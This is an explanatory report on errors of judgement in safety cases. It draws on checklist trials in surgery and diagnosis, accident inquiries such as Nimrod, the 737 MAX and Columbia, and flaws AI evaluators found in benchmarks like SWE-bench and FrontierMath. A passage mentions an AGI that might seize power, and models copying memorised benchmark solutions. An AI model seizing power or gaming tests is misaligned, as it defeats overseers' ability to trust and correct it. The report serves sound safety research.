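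Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial in reply, and a summary of his remarks appeared under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. That doubt has some basis. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there were 77% lower than before for patients whose teams completed the whole list, and no lower for the others. This comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because staff may be more likely to skip it in a desperate emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger.

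How hospitals introduced the checklists may also matter. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer set of checklists covering care from admission to discharge.

There is also substantial evidence that studies exaggerate the benefits of checklists. Hospitals that volunteer for safety research may be unusually keen to improve, and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If only the six had published their results, readers would have seen six apparently successful trials.

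Differences between the patients explain part of the gap. About 61% of the procedures in Ontario were day cases, compared with roughly 10% in the WHO study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the four richer hospitals of the WHO study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could also have been chance. The two studies' results for deaths in wealthy countries are therefore closer than their headline figures. Their results for complications still differ, with the rate falling from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals. Urbach and colleagues had to take their complication rates from administrative records, which are less reliable than a review of patients' charts.

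None of these studies isolates the effect of a checklist. The Michigan programme is still a useful model because staff knew which precautions prevented infections, could stop a colleague who omitted one, and found out within a month whether infections were falling. AI developers can reproduce the first two conditions for some of their work. The third is much harder because nobody counts the false conclusions in safety cases each month, so a developer that completes every item on its checklist may have no way to tell whether the checklist is working.

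### Checklists against wrong diagnoses

Trials of diagnostic checklists are a harder and more relevant test than trials of surgical checklists. A surgical team usually knows what it is supposed to do, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis has to work out what is wrong, and often fails because she never considers the right answer or settles on another too early. A developer deciding what its test results mean faces a problem more like the doctor's.

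Some of these lists are general reminders that apply to any patient. One example is *TWED*, which stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026) explains that TWED prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis, look for alternatives, check the evidence and consider what might be influencing their judgement. Other lists give the possible causes of a particular symptom. A list for breathlessness, for instance, would include pneumonia and heart failure.

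*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a randomised experiment. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, choosing from 30 diagnostic tests. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group received a general prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining students received the same prompt with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right answer in only half of their cases, and the researchers had told them it might be missing.

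| Help the students received | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 |
| General prompt to consider alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| Prompt and a list that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| Prompt and a list that lacked the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |

Only the list with the right answer produced a clear improvement. The general prompt may have had no effect, and the apparent harm from the incomplete list could also be chance. More worryingly, both versions of the list raised confidence by about 10 points compared with no help, after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty and whether the students were right. Students with the incomplete list were therefore more confident without being any more accurate.

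If these percentages held generally, a list would need to include the right diagnosis in only about one case in five to be better than no list. A list for a common symptom that doctors have studied for generations could easily meet that standard. Nobody can say how often a list of known dangers would include the one that matters for a new AI model, and the calculation leaves out the harm from false confidence.

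The students also sometimes wrote down the right diagnosis in their notes but did not choose it. With the general prompt, they wrote it down in 69% of cases and chose it in only 53%. When the supplied list contained the right diagnosis, they wrote it down in 89% of cases and chose it in 75%. A list can help someone think of a possibility, but they still have to weigh it correctly.

One experiment with students cannot settle the matter, and reviews of the wider research differ. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) combined 26 studies of tools meant to improve doctors' reasoning and estimated a small gain in accuracy (*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*). *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, another systematic review, included four studies of checklists. Two in cardiology showed better accuracy, while a checklist of symptoms did no better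 than usual care. The American health research agency AHRQ also describes the studies as few and their results as mixed.

Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, were more optimistic, finding that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped. In cognitive forcing, doctors must deliberately look for alternatives. In guided reflection, they go back to the facts of the case and work through the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which involves much more than being reminded to avoid bias. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed earlier work on general checklists and concluded that nobody had yet shown that these substantially reduce errors.

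The type of error also matters. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists diagnosed mental disorders from written case descriptions. Checklists improved their overall accuracy and made them less likely to diagnose a disorder that wasn't there. But therapists who used checklists missed more real disorders than those who relied on open judgement, and they were more confident. In a safety case, the equivalent of a missed disorder is a dangerous model declared safe by its developer. A checklist that improved overall accuracy but made this error more common could leave the public worse off.

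### The dispute about AI

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much to borrow from fields such as aviation and medicine. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, wrote that the best practices of other engineering professions would be enough to make AI safe. He called rejecting these practices wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" that clever people had ever made. A year later he argued for hundreds of pages of documentation specifying how AI should behave in different applications and how much error to tolerate.

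In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, describes how some of his former colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, including an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part should do and what conditions it would face. They understood the equipment well enough to predict its performance, and designed tests to produce measurements they could compare with those predictions. A test that only reported a pass would have revealed little about what their models had left out.

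Byrnes recalls "lots of box-checking" while the engineers assembled the parts and wrote the software. But the boxes came from a specification, which was based on an understanding of the task. Engineers call checking a product against its specification *verification*, and checking the specification against what people need *validation*. A checklist is well suited to verification. Staff using one would find that they had tested the wrong version of Wren, but they would need validation to find out whether the 40 tasks represent real attacks.

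Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed yet. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it could do things its developers had not imagined. He thinks a long list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either, because a clever system that followed only the letter of the list would find loopholes. If developers could make it follow the spirit, they would not need a long list.

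Byrnes still thinks developers need engineering discipline. An AGI that could seize power would have to behave well at its first real opportunity to do so, just as the instrument had to work on its first trip to the sun. He considers the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for this, although he does not know how to apply them to AGI. He also thinks that today's companies lack the culture and the time to try, and that most don't even want to.

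One reader of Byrnes's post broadly agreed with him but said the argument might seem counterintuitive because developers already write large specifications for today's chatbots and keep extending them, and because many people trust current trends more than abstract arguments that AGI will be different. Another reader objected that developers could still achieve very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. If conditions after release differ from those in the tests, a developer needs to understand the system well enough to predict what it will do in the new conditions.

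Other readers suggested specifying only the outcomes to prevent, or applying reliability engineering to simpler equipment around the AI, such as a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. The second suggestion fits the evidence on checklists well, because staff can operate the switch and see whether the power goes off, whereas they cannot confirm a model's good intentions by looking at it.

Another criticism is that ill-suited checklists can get people used to breaking rules. Researchers have studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear aircraft carriers, which have few accidents despite doing dangerous and complicated work. In online discussions among AI safety researchers, some participants doubt that AI companies can copy them. Air traffic controllers do broadly the same work every day and soon learn of their mistakes, while AI researchers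 often work on problems that nobody has solved before. These critics fear that borrowed procedures would become symbolic. If a rule is burdensome and doesn't fit the work, people start to break it, and when nothing bad happens, they get used to doing so. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

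The opposite complaint is that AI companies have not adopted even the ordinary practices of a mature industry. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a personal essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, contrasts AI developers with oil refineries, where staff estimate the probability and consequences of each danger before and after they take precautions. The engineer knew of no major AI developer that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its own precautions.

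The essay also distinguishes *evident failures*, which people notice during normal work, from *hidden failures*, which they notice only when they need the thing that has failed. A flat tyre on a moving car is evident, while a flat spare is hidden until the driver needs it. Many protections around an AI model could have hidden failures. If an alert that should pause a dangerous training run has stopped working, nothing looks different until a dangerous run occurs. Staff would find the fault if a checklist had them regularly trigger the alert on purpose and confirm that the run stops.

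The critics are right about much of AI research, but a checklist can still work in a field this new if someone can observe the answer to each item. Medicine is full of uncertainty too, and the WHO list covers only steps that people understand. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training runs include some items with observable answers and some without. Anyone can test whether the automatic pause works, but a tick beside "full account of the remaining risk" would confirm only that someone had written an account, even if the account were wrong.

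It is also reasonable to worry that checklists will become a ritual. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of their checklists but improved little, although we can't tell from the study whether staff were ticking items without doing the checks. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the list short, giving the person who reads it the authority to stop a release, and checking a sample of ticked items against the original records.

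### What a checklist could do for Wren

The safety case for Wren contained four errors. Simple checklist items would catch two of them, the mistyped score and the forgotten tests, because the right answers are in the developer's own files.

The 20% limit is harder for a checklist to catch, because the staff had carried it over from models that could not run programs. Judging by the diagnostic experiments, a general reminder to question assumptions would probably achieve little. An item such as "Where did this limit come from, and what has changed since?" would at least direct attention to the right fact. Once a developer has made this mistake, it can add a more specific item, such as "Can the new model run programs?" Checklists can therefore stop people from repeating known errors of judgement.

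The same is true of the belief that 40 small, separate problems represent real attacks. If an earlier reviewer had noticed that attackers combine weaknesses across a network, the developer could include a specific question about that in the checklist. Otherwise the question has to be open-ended, and staff who believe their tasks are representative will give a sincere but wrong answer. The checklist is therefore most useful when it requires someone else to answer.

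| Error in Wren's case | What the item would say | Could it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The staff typed 2 when the log showed 12 solved tasks. | "One person reads each score from the test log while another compares it with the safety case." | Yes, if the reader uses the original log and not the writers' notes. |
| The staff forgot to repeat the tests on the final version. | "The identifier of the tested model matches that of the model for release." | Yes. Software can make the comparison and block the release. |
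| The staff used a 20% limit set for models that could only give advice. | "Name the model for which we set this limit. List what the new model can do that the old one could not." | Sometimes. The item brings up the relevant fact, but the staff must see why it matters. |
| The staff believed that the 40 tasks represented real attacks. | "A specialist in real attacks who did not choose the tasks has listed what they leave out." | Only if the specialist knows what is missing. The item can confirm that the review took place but not that it was right. |

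## How have judgement errors entered safety cases in other industries?

Much of the public evidence about errors of judgement in safety cases comes from accident inquiries, because investigators can obtain old drafts and emails and question the people who wrote them, while reviewers usually have only the finished document. Inquiries into the loss of a British military aircraft, two American-built airliners and a space shuttle each describe a different error. Only the military aircraft had a formal safety case. For the airliners and the shuttle, engineers wrote hazard analyses, in which they similarly used evidence to argue that it was safe to fly.

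### The Nimrod and the belief that it was already safe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

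The safety case for RAF Nimrod XV230 was only 18 months old when the aircraft was lost. According to Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* quotes Haddon-Cave naming two fire risks that they missed, one from a hot-air duct and one from a modification for in-flight refuelling. He concluded that a careful team would have found both and prevented the accident.

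Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, attributed the result to the people involved assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that Haddon-Cave traced the accident to design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989. The RAF had therefore been flying a different design for much of those 30 years, and had flown the latest one for only about 16 years when the safety case was complete. If the fleet had a 5% chance each year of losing an aircraft to such a fire (an invented figure), it would still have had a 44% chance of going 16 years without such a loss. Earlier incidents could also have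 served as a warning.

The belief also affected how the people writing the safety case understood their task. The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander note in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017) that people saw the case in advance as an opportunity to support "the high level of corporate confidence" in the aircraft. A team with that aim will tend to collect documents that support the conclusion, and the engineer Nancy Leveson objects that safety cases in general invite such confirmation bias.

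The ministry, as the customer, and QinetiQ, as the independent adviser, could both have caught the error. But Haddon-Cave said the assumption of safety was widespread among those involved, so consulting another organisation did not add a different view. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry simply accepted that BAE Systems had done the job. Haddon-Cave told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference that reorganisation and funding cuts had also distracted the ministry.

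The safety case also had problems other than errors of judgement. Haddon-Cave called its production "a story of incompetence, complacency and cynicism" and found errors throughout, some of which may have been slips or violations. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would set out to find dangers. Rae and Alexander thought a new name would cause confusion but agreed that the stated goal affects what people find.

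### The 737 MAX and an assumption about pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed about twelve minutes after take-off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same model crashed about six minutes after take-off. Everyone on board both aircraft died. Investigators focused on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2021) later listed two main problems with the design: MCAS relied on a single sensor, and it could command the nose down repeatedly.

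Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In a hazard assessment, engineers suppose that a function fails, judge how severe the consequences would be, and decide how much protection the function needs. The severity depends partly on the pilots. If they notice and correct the failure at once, it is a nuisance, but if they don't, it can destroy the aircraft. Shepardson (2019) reported that Boeing's assessments assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions".

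The assumption had some basis, because pilots already had a procedure for runaway trim, in which the tail surface that controls the nose moves without a command. Boeing expected them to recognise an MCAS failure as runaway trim, according to Flying. But the crews who crashed faced several alarms and alerts at once. In remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said the crews had not responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

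Boeing's engineers made a modelling error by assuming that pilots would be dealing with one problem, when a real failure could present them with many. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) explains that the FAA, which had to certify the aircraft, had guidance that allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions and gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. An official checking Boeing's assessment against this guidance could have found that it complied. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB therefore directed its recommendations at the FAA and asked for better ways to validate what manufacturers assume about pilots.

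Boeing also had a commercial reason to believe that pilots needed little preparation. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists limited "Level B" training among the aircraft's design objectives. The Lion Air crash was evidence against the assumption about pilots, but the model was still flying when the second crash happened less than five months later.

Boeing's redesign made safety depend less on how quickly the pilots reacted. Shepardson reported that MCAS would compare two sensors, stay off if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally act only once. The FAA appointed independent specialists to evaluate the changes, and their conclusions appear in its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

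AI developers can make the same error about their own staff. In Buhl and colleagues' imaginary case, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to an employee. If the developer tests employees with one obvious flag at a time, it will not learn how they respond to a flag about dangerous misuse among hundreds of false alarms.

### Columbia and a model used outside its range

In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, extremely hot air got in through the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an unusually detailed account because engineers had spent part of the mission analysing the strike.

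They used an equation called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Engineers developed the original version in 1966 to study impacts by tiny meteoroids. Others later adapted it to the tiles and checked it against tests with small pieces of ice and foam.

| Input | Range for which engineers had validated Crater | Value for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
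| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's proportions, density and speed were within the range of the tests, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest piece tested. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the penetration depth that Crater predicts grows in proportion to the diameter. Nobody had tested whether this held for such large pieces, because engineers had not believed that one could hit the shuttle.

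Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team decided that the real damage would be smaller. Crater had overestimated the damage in the tests, so engineers regarded it as "conservative", and it did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But Crater was known to be conservative only for debris like that in the tests. Its accuracy for other debris was unknown, so the team had no good reason to think the prediction was too high.

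The foam had actually hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon. For this material, the team used a similar equation that engineers had checked against small pieces of ice. It predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and the foam struck the edge at 21 degrees in one of the team's scenarios. The team judged that the foam would not penetrate the edge because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody did another analysis.

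Using Crater so far outside its range was a modelling error. It was also a conceptual error to treat the equation as always conservative when it had only been shown to be conservative in certain tests. The staff in the fictional Wren case made a similar mistake when they kept a 20% limit that had suited weaker models.

NASA had several safeguards against a bad analysis:

- **Training:** Boeing had certified the engineer who ran Crater, but he had used it only twice before. He had reservations about using it for this foam and did not consult the company's more experienced analysts in California.
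- **Further evidence:** Engineers made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit. Managers asked who wanted the images instead of whether they were needed, and nobody took any.
- **Safety staff:** Safety representatives attended the meetings but did not challenge the analysis. When one contractor asked about it, a representative told him that it was adequate.
- **Management review:** On 24 January, managers heard that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit. They soon moved on to how much repair the shuttle would need after landing.

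The managers were also used to foam coming off. The shuttle's original design requirements ruled out shedding debris that could endanger the crew, but foam had come off on many flights and the shuttles had landed safely. Before the previous flight, a report had put the chance of losing foam from this part of the tank at 1%. Rae and Alexander explain that the calculation left out several known losses and assumed that no foam was lost on flights with no record of a loss. A later review put the chance at about 10%.

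Managers wanted engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which reversed the usual burden of proof. This demand was especially hard to meet because the managers had not obtained the images that might have provided the proof.

### Fallacies in published safety cases

A fallacy is a step in an argument that does not support its conclusion, even if it seems to. To find out how common fallacies are, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues collected eight published safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and selected three that non-specialists could follow. They did not choose any of these arguments because of an accident, so their study usefully complements the inquiries.

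EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had produced two of the arguments. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary case for managing all of its members' airspace as one system. The third argument was that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. Two of the researchers separately read each argument, then agreed which of their criticisms were justified.

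| Fallacy | What is wrong | Aircraft separation | Nuclear waste | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons | The evidence does not bear on the claim. | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading language | A word is vague or has several meanings. | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts from the claim. | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Omission of key evidence | The argument leaves out evidence that it needs. | 1 | 2 | 2 |
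| Hasty generalisation | There is too little evidence for the claim. | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong conclusion | The evidence supports a different claim. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Composition | The authors infer that the whole is safe because its parts are. | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 | 2 | 14 |

The separation case gave four reasons for its claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three stated that someone had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training would work. The whole-airspace case argued that each region would be safe but did not consider what happens when one region's controllers hand an aircraft over to the next. The waste case was much stronger, although it gave no evidence for its claim to have treated uncertainties conservatively.

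These totals are only a rough guide to how badly the authors reasoned. In the separation case, 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" were one inference repeated. The two readers also agreed on only 4 of the 29 fallacies in that case, partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated inference. Each found two examples of misleading language, but not the same two. Even people looking for faulty reasoning can therefore miss much of what a colleague finds.

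Greenwell and colleagues combined their results with five existing lists of fallacies to produce a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight categories. One of them, oversimplification, means relying on a model without showing that it corresponds to the real system, and it fits Columbia well. Another, arguing from ignorance, means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. The 99% estimate for the foam was an example, because missing records were counted as safe flights. The taxonomy makes an exception when a thorough search for counter-evidence has found none.

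Looking for fallacies could not have caught all the errors in the three accidents. A logical argument can still start from a false assumption, as Boeing's did about pilots. The researchers also left out wishful thinking, because safety case authors are very unlikely to write that something is true because they want it to be. The Nimrod team's belief could therefore have influenced which hazards they looked for without appearing as a step in the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies defeaters, a broader idea that includes reasons to doubt an assumption.

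Greenwell and colleagues judged only the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe, and a safe system can have a badly argued case. They planned controlled trials to test whether their taxonomy helps reviewers spot fallacies, but the taxonomy alone is not evidence that it does.

### Safety work that cannot reveal a problem

Rae and Alexander use the term *probative blindness* for a safety activity that makes people more confident than its results justify. They found examples in the Columbia accident, battery failures on the Boeing 787, the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and four deaths during an Australian home-insulation programme. In each case, they identified activities that concerned a cause of the accident and that people had expected to provide information about safety, but that did not change the decision-makers' beliefs.

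The clearest example is the inspection of the Boeing 787's batteries. Their manufacturer, GS Yuasa, scanned every battery for wrinkles and stray debris and rejected fewer than 1%. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show these defects.

An example shows why the scans were such weak evidence. Suppose 10% of batteries are defective. If a scanner passes 99% of batteries whether or not they have a defect, 10% of those that pass are still defective, so the scan has provided no information. If it passes 99% of sound batteries but only 10% of defective ones, about 1% of those that pass are defective. The manufacturer could have found the problem by scanning a battery with a known wrinkle.

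Other tests reveal a problem, but people explain the result away. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew reduced the pressure in a pipe to check whether the cement had sealed the well. The pressure rose again, and they should have concluded that the seal was leaking. Instead, they attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", in which surrounding fluid squeezed the pipe, and kept testing in a different way until they got a result they could count as a pass. The well blew out the same day, and 11 people died.

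A weak test can also appear stronger as more people rely on it. GS Yuasa had properly documented only one test in which it drove a nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this test that a failure in one cell would not spread to the others. Another supplier, Thales, used this conclusion in its analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis in its own, and the FAA approved the result. Nobody had checked GS Yuasa's conclusion, although it seemed to have passed through several layers of review.

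Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make this kind of failure more likely:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- They care more about complying with a procedure than about safety.
- They regard an analysis as successful if it finds no problems.
- Managers want certainty and a quick end to the matter.
- The analysts lack the skills, information or suitable methods.
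- The analysts work apart from the people who design or operate the system.
- It would be difficult or embarrassing to act on a problem.

They present this list as cautious hypotheses. They also say that the same conditions are common in ordinary organisations, so a manager who recognises several of them has reason to look harder but cannot conclude that an accident is coming.

They are less critical of the Columbia engineers than the word "blindness" suggests. The team's analysis was informative, and its members still worried about how uncertain it was. That uncertainty disappeared as others summarised the results for senior managers, and improving Crater would not have prevented this. The managers took the results as confirmation that the damage was minor.

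### What accident inquiries cannot show

Inquiries begin with a failure, so they cannot show how often a particular error leads to one. Suppose that 90% of the safety cases that preceded accidents were written by people who believed from the start that the system was safe. If the same were true of 90% of all safety cases, this belief would not help to identify the dangerous ones. To measure its effect, a researcher would also need safety cases for systems that never had an accident, and few people investigate those systems in as much depth.

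For the same reason, inquiries are a poor guide to how well reviews work. If QinetiQ or the FAA had found the fault in time, there would have been no accident and probably no public inquiry. Inquiries therefore mostly record faults that reviewers missed.

Hindsight also affects investigators' judgement. During the Columbia inquiry, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said of Crater, "Obviously it was wrong, but that is hindsight." FlightGlobal reported that he was not yet ready to conclude that the engineers had done the analysis incorrectly. The board's final report described "a flawed analysis". The board had gathered much more evidence by then, including the engineers' emails, so the change may not be due to hindsight. It is still hard to know how a careful reviewer would have judged the same analysis without knowing that the shuttle would be lost.

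Claims about what would have prevented an accident are less certain than the physical findings. Investigators can establish that fuel ignited on a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have saved XV230 also assumes that its authors would have recognised the danger, that the ministry would have believed them, and that the RAF would have fixed the aircraft in time. Rae and Alexander's study has a similar weakness because they accepted the inquiries' claims about causes at face value.

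They therefore want researchers to study safety work in organisations that have not had an accident, and to ask how often an analysis leads to significant changes in a system's design or operation.

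## What mistakes have AI developers and evaluators found in their own safety evidence?

In 2026 several AI developers and evaluators disclosed errors in their own tests and procedures. Most had done no known harm, so accident inquiries would have missed them. The disclosed errors are a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed and an organisation chose to publish. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in Anthropic's August report, but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. A developer that admits more errors than its competitors may be more open rather than more careless.

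### Faulty test questions

Developers often measure a model's ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before a programmer fixed it. Software then checks the model's version with tests the model cannot see.

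OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called the ability to complete software engineering tasks a key part of the "Medium" level for autonomy in the company's safety framework. The original SWE-bench contained unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 reviewed tasks still had serious flaws. At least six engineers reviewed each task, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a model that fixed the bug but gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left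 out. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

An inability argument depends on the tasks that a model fails, and OpenAI examined those tasks. More than half of them were flawed, so failing them was little evidence that the model lacked the ability. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed, so a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would have scored at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9% and progress had slowed, which a reader could easily have taken for a limit of the models.

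Another fault raised scores. The software projects are public, so developers may have trained their models on the original repairs. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because the benchmark's faults could make a score either too low or too high, there is no simple way to correct it.

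The unfair tests reflect a conceptual error. Programmers had written them to check one particular repair, but the benchmark used them to decide whether any repair was correct. This classification is open to dispute, because OpenAI knew about overly specific tests in 2024 and tried to remove them. One could therefore argue that the concept was sound and the 2024 reviewers missed many faults. Treating the tasks as new to the models was a modelling error.

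OpenAI found the problems when it asked whether the slow progress was due to the models or to the tasks. A checklist item such as "three experts have reviewed each task" would not have helped, because three experts had already reviewed each one. A better item would require an engineer who has not seen the tests to solve each task from its description. If a correct solution fails the tests, the task is faulty.

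OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It had found fewer signs that models had seen the answers than in the older benchmark, but it reported no comparable audit of the new benchmark's tests. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the advice and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number may be higher.

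Models had already scored 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

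OpenAI made an error of judgement when it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It had just found two kinds of fault in the old benchmark, and it could have caught the error by listing both and checking the replacement for each.

A similar case is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that experts in the field wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by 12 June the organisation had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

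Epoch's notices do not explain how the errors arose, so it is unclear which were slips, such as a mistyped answer, and which were errors of judgement, such as relying on a false proof. A checklist would probably have caught few of either kind, because experts had already vetted the problems and checking one can take a specialist days. Reviewers found the errors once AI systems could help. OpenAI likewise says better models have made faults in benchmarks easier to find. This help comes late for an inability argument, because a developer makes that argument while its models are still weak.

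Such faults could change the verdict on the fictional model Wren. Its developer would accept Wren as harmless if it scored under 20%, meaning it solved fewer than 8 of 40 tasks. If 17 of the 40 tasks were impossible, Wren could solve 7 of the 23 sound ones, or 30%, and still pass.

### A penalty in METR's calculation

Even with sound tasks, evaluators have to turn the results into an estimate of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and typically lets it attempt each one eight times. It then fits a curve to the results:

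success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

The calculation should choose the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explained that the software had also been applying a penalty that grew with the square of β, which favoured flatter curves. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so flattening their curves moves the point of 50% success to a longer task, and the penalty made these models look more capable. METR effectively removed it on 3 March 2026, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

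METR calls the penalty a mistake but has not said how it happened or who noticed it. It was a lapse if someone meant to switch the penalty off and forgot, or a modelling error if they left it in because they thought it would make no difference. In either case, a checklist could have caught it by requiring a colleague to compare the formula in the software with the intended one. METR could also have run the software on invented results with a known time horizon and checked whether it recovered that horizon.

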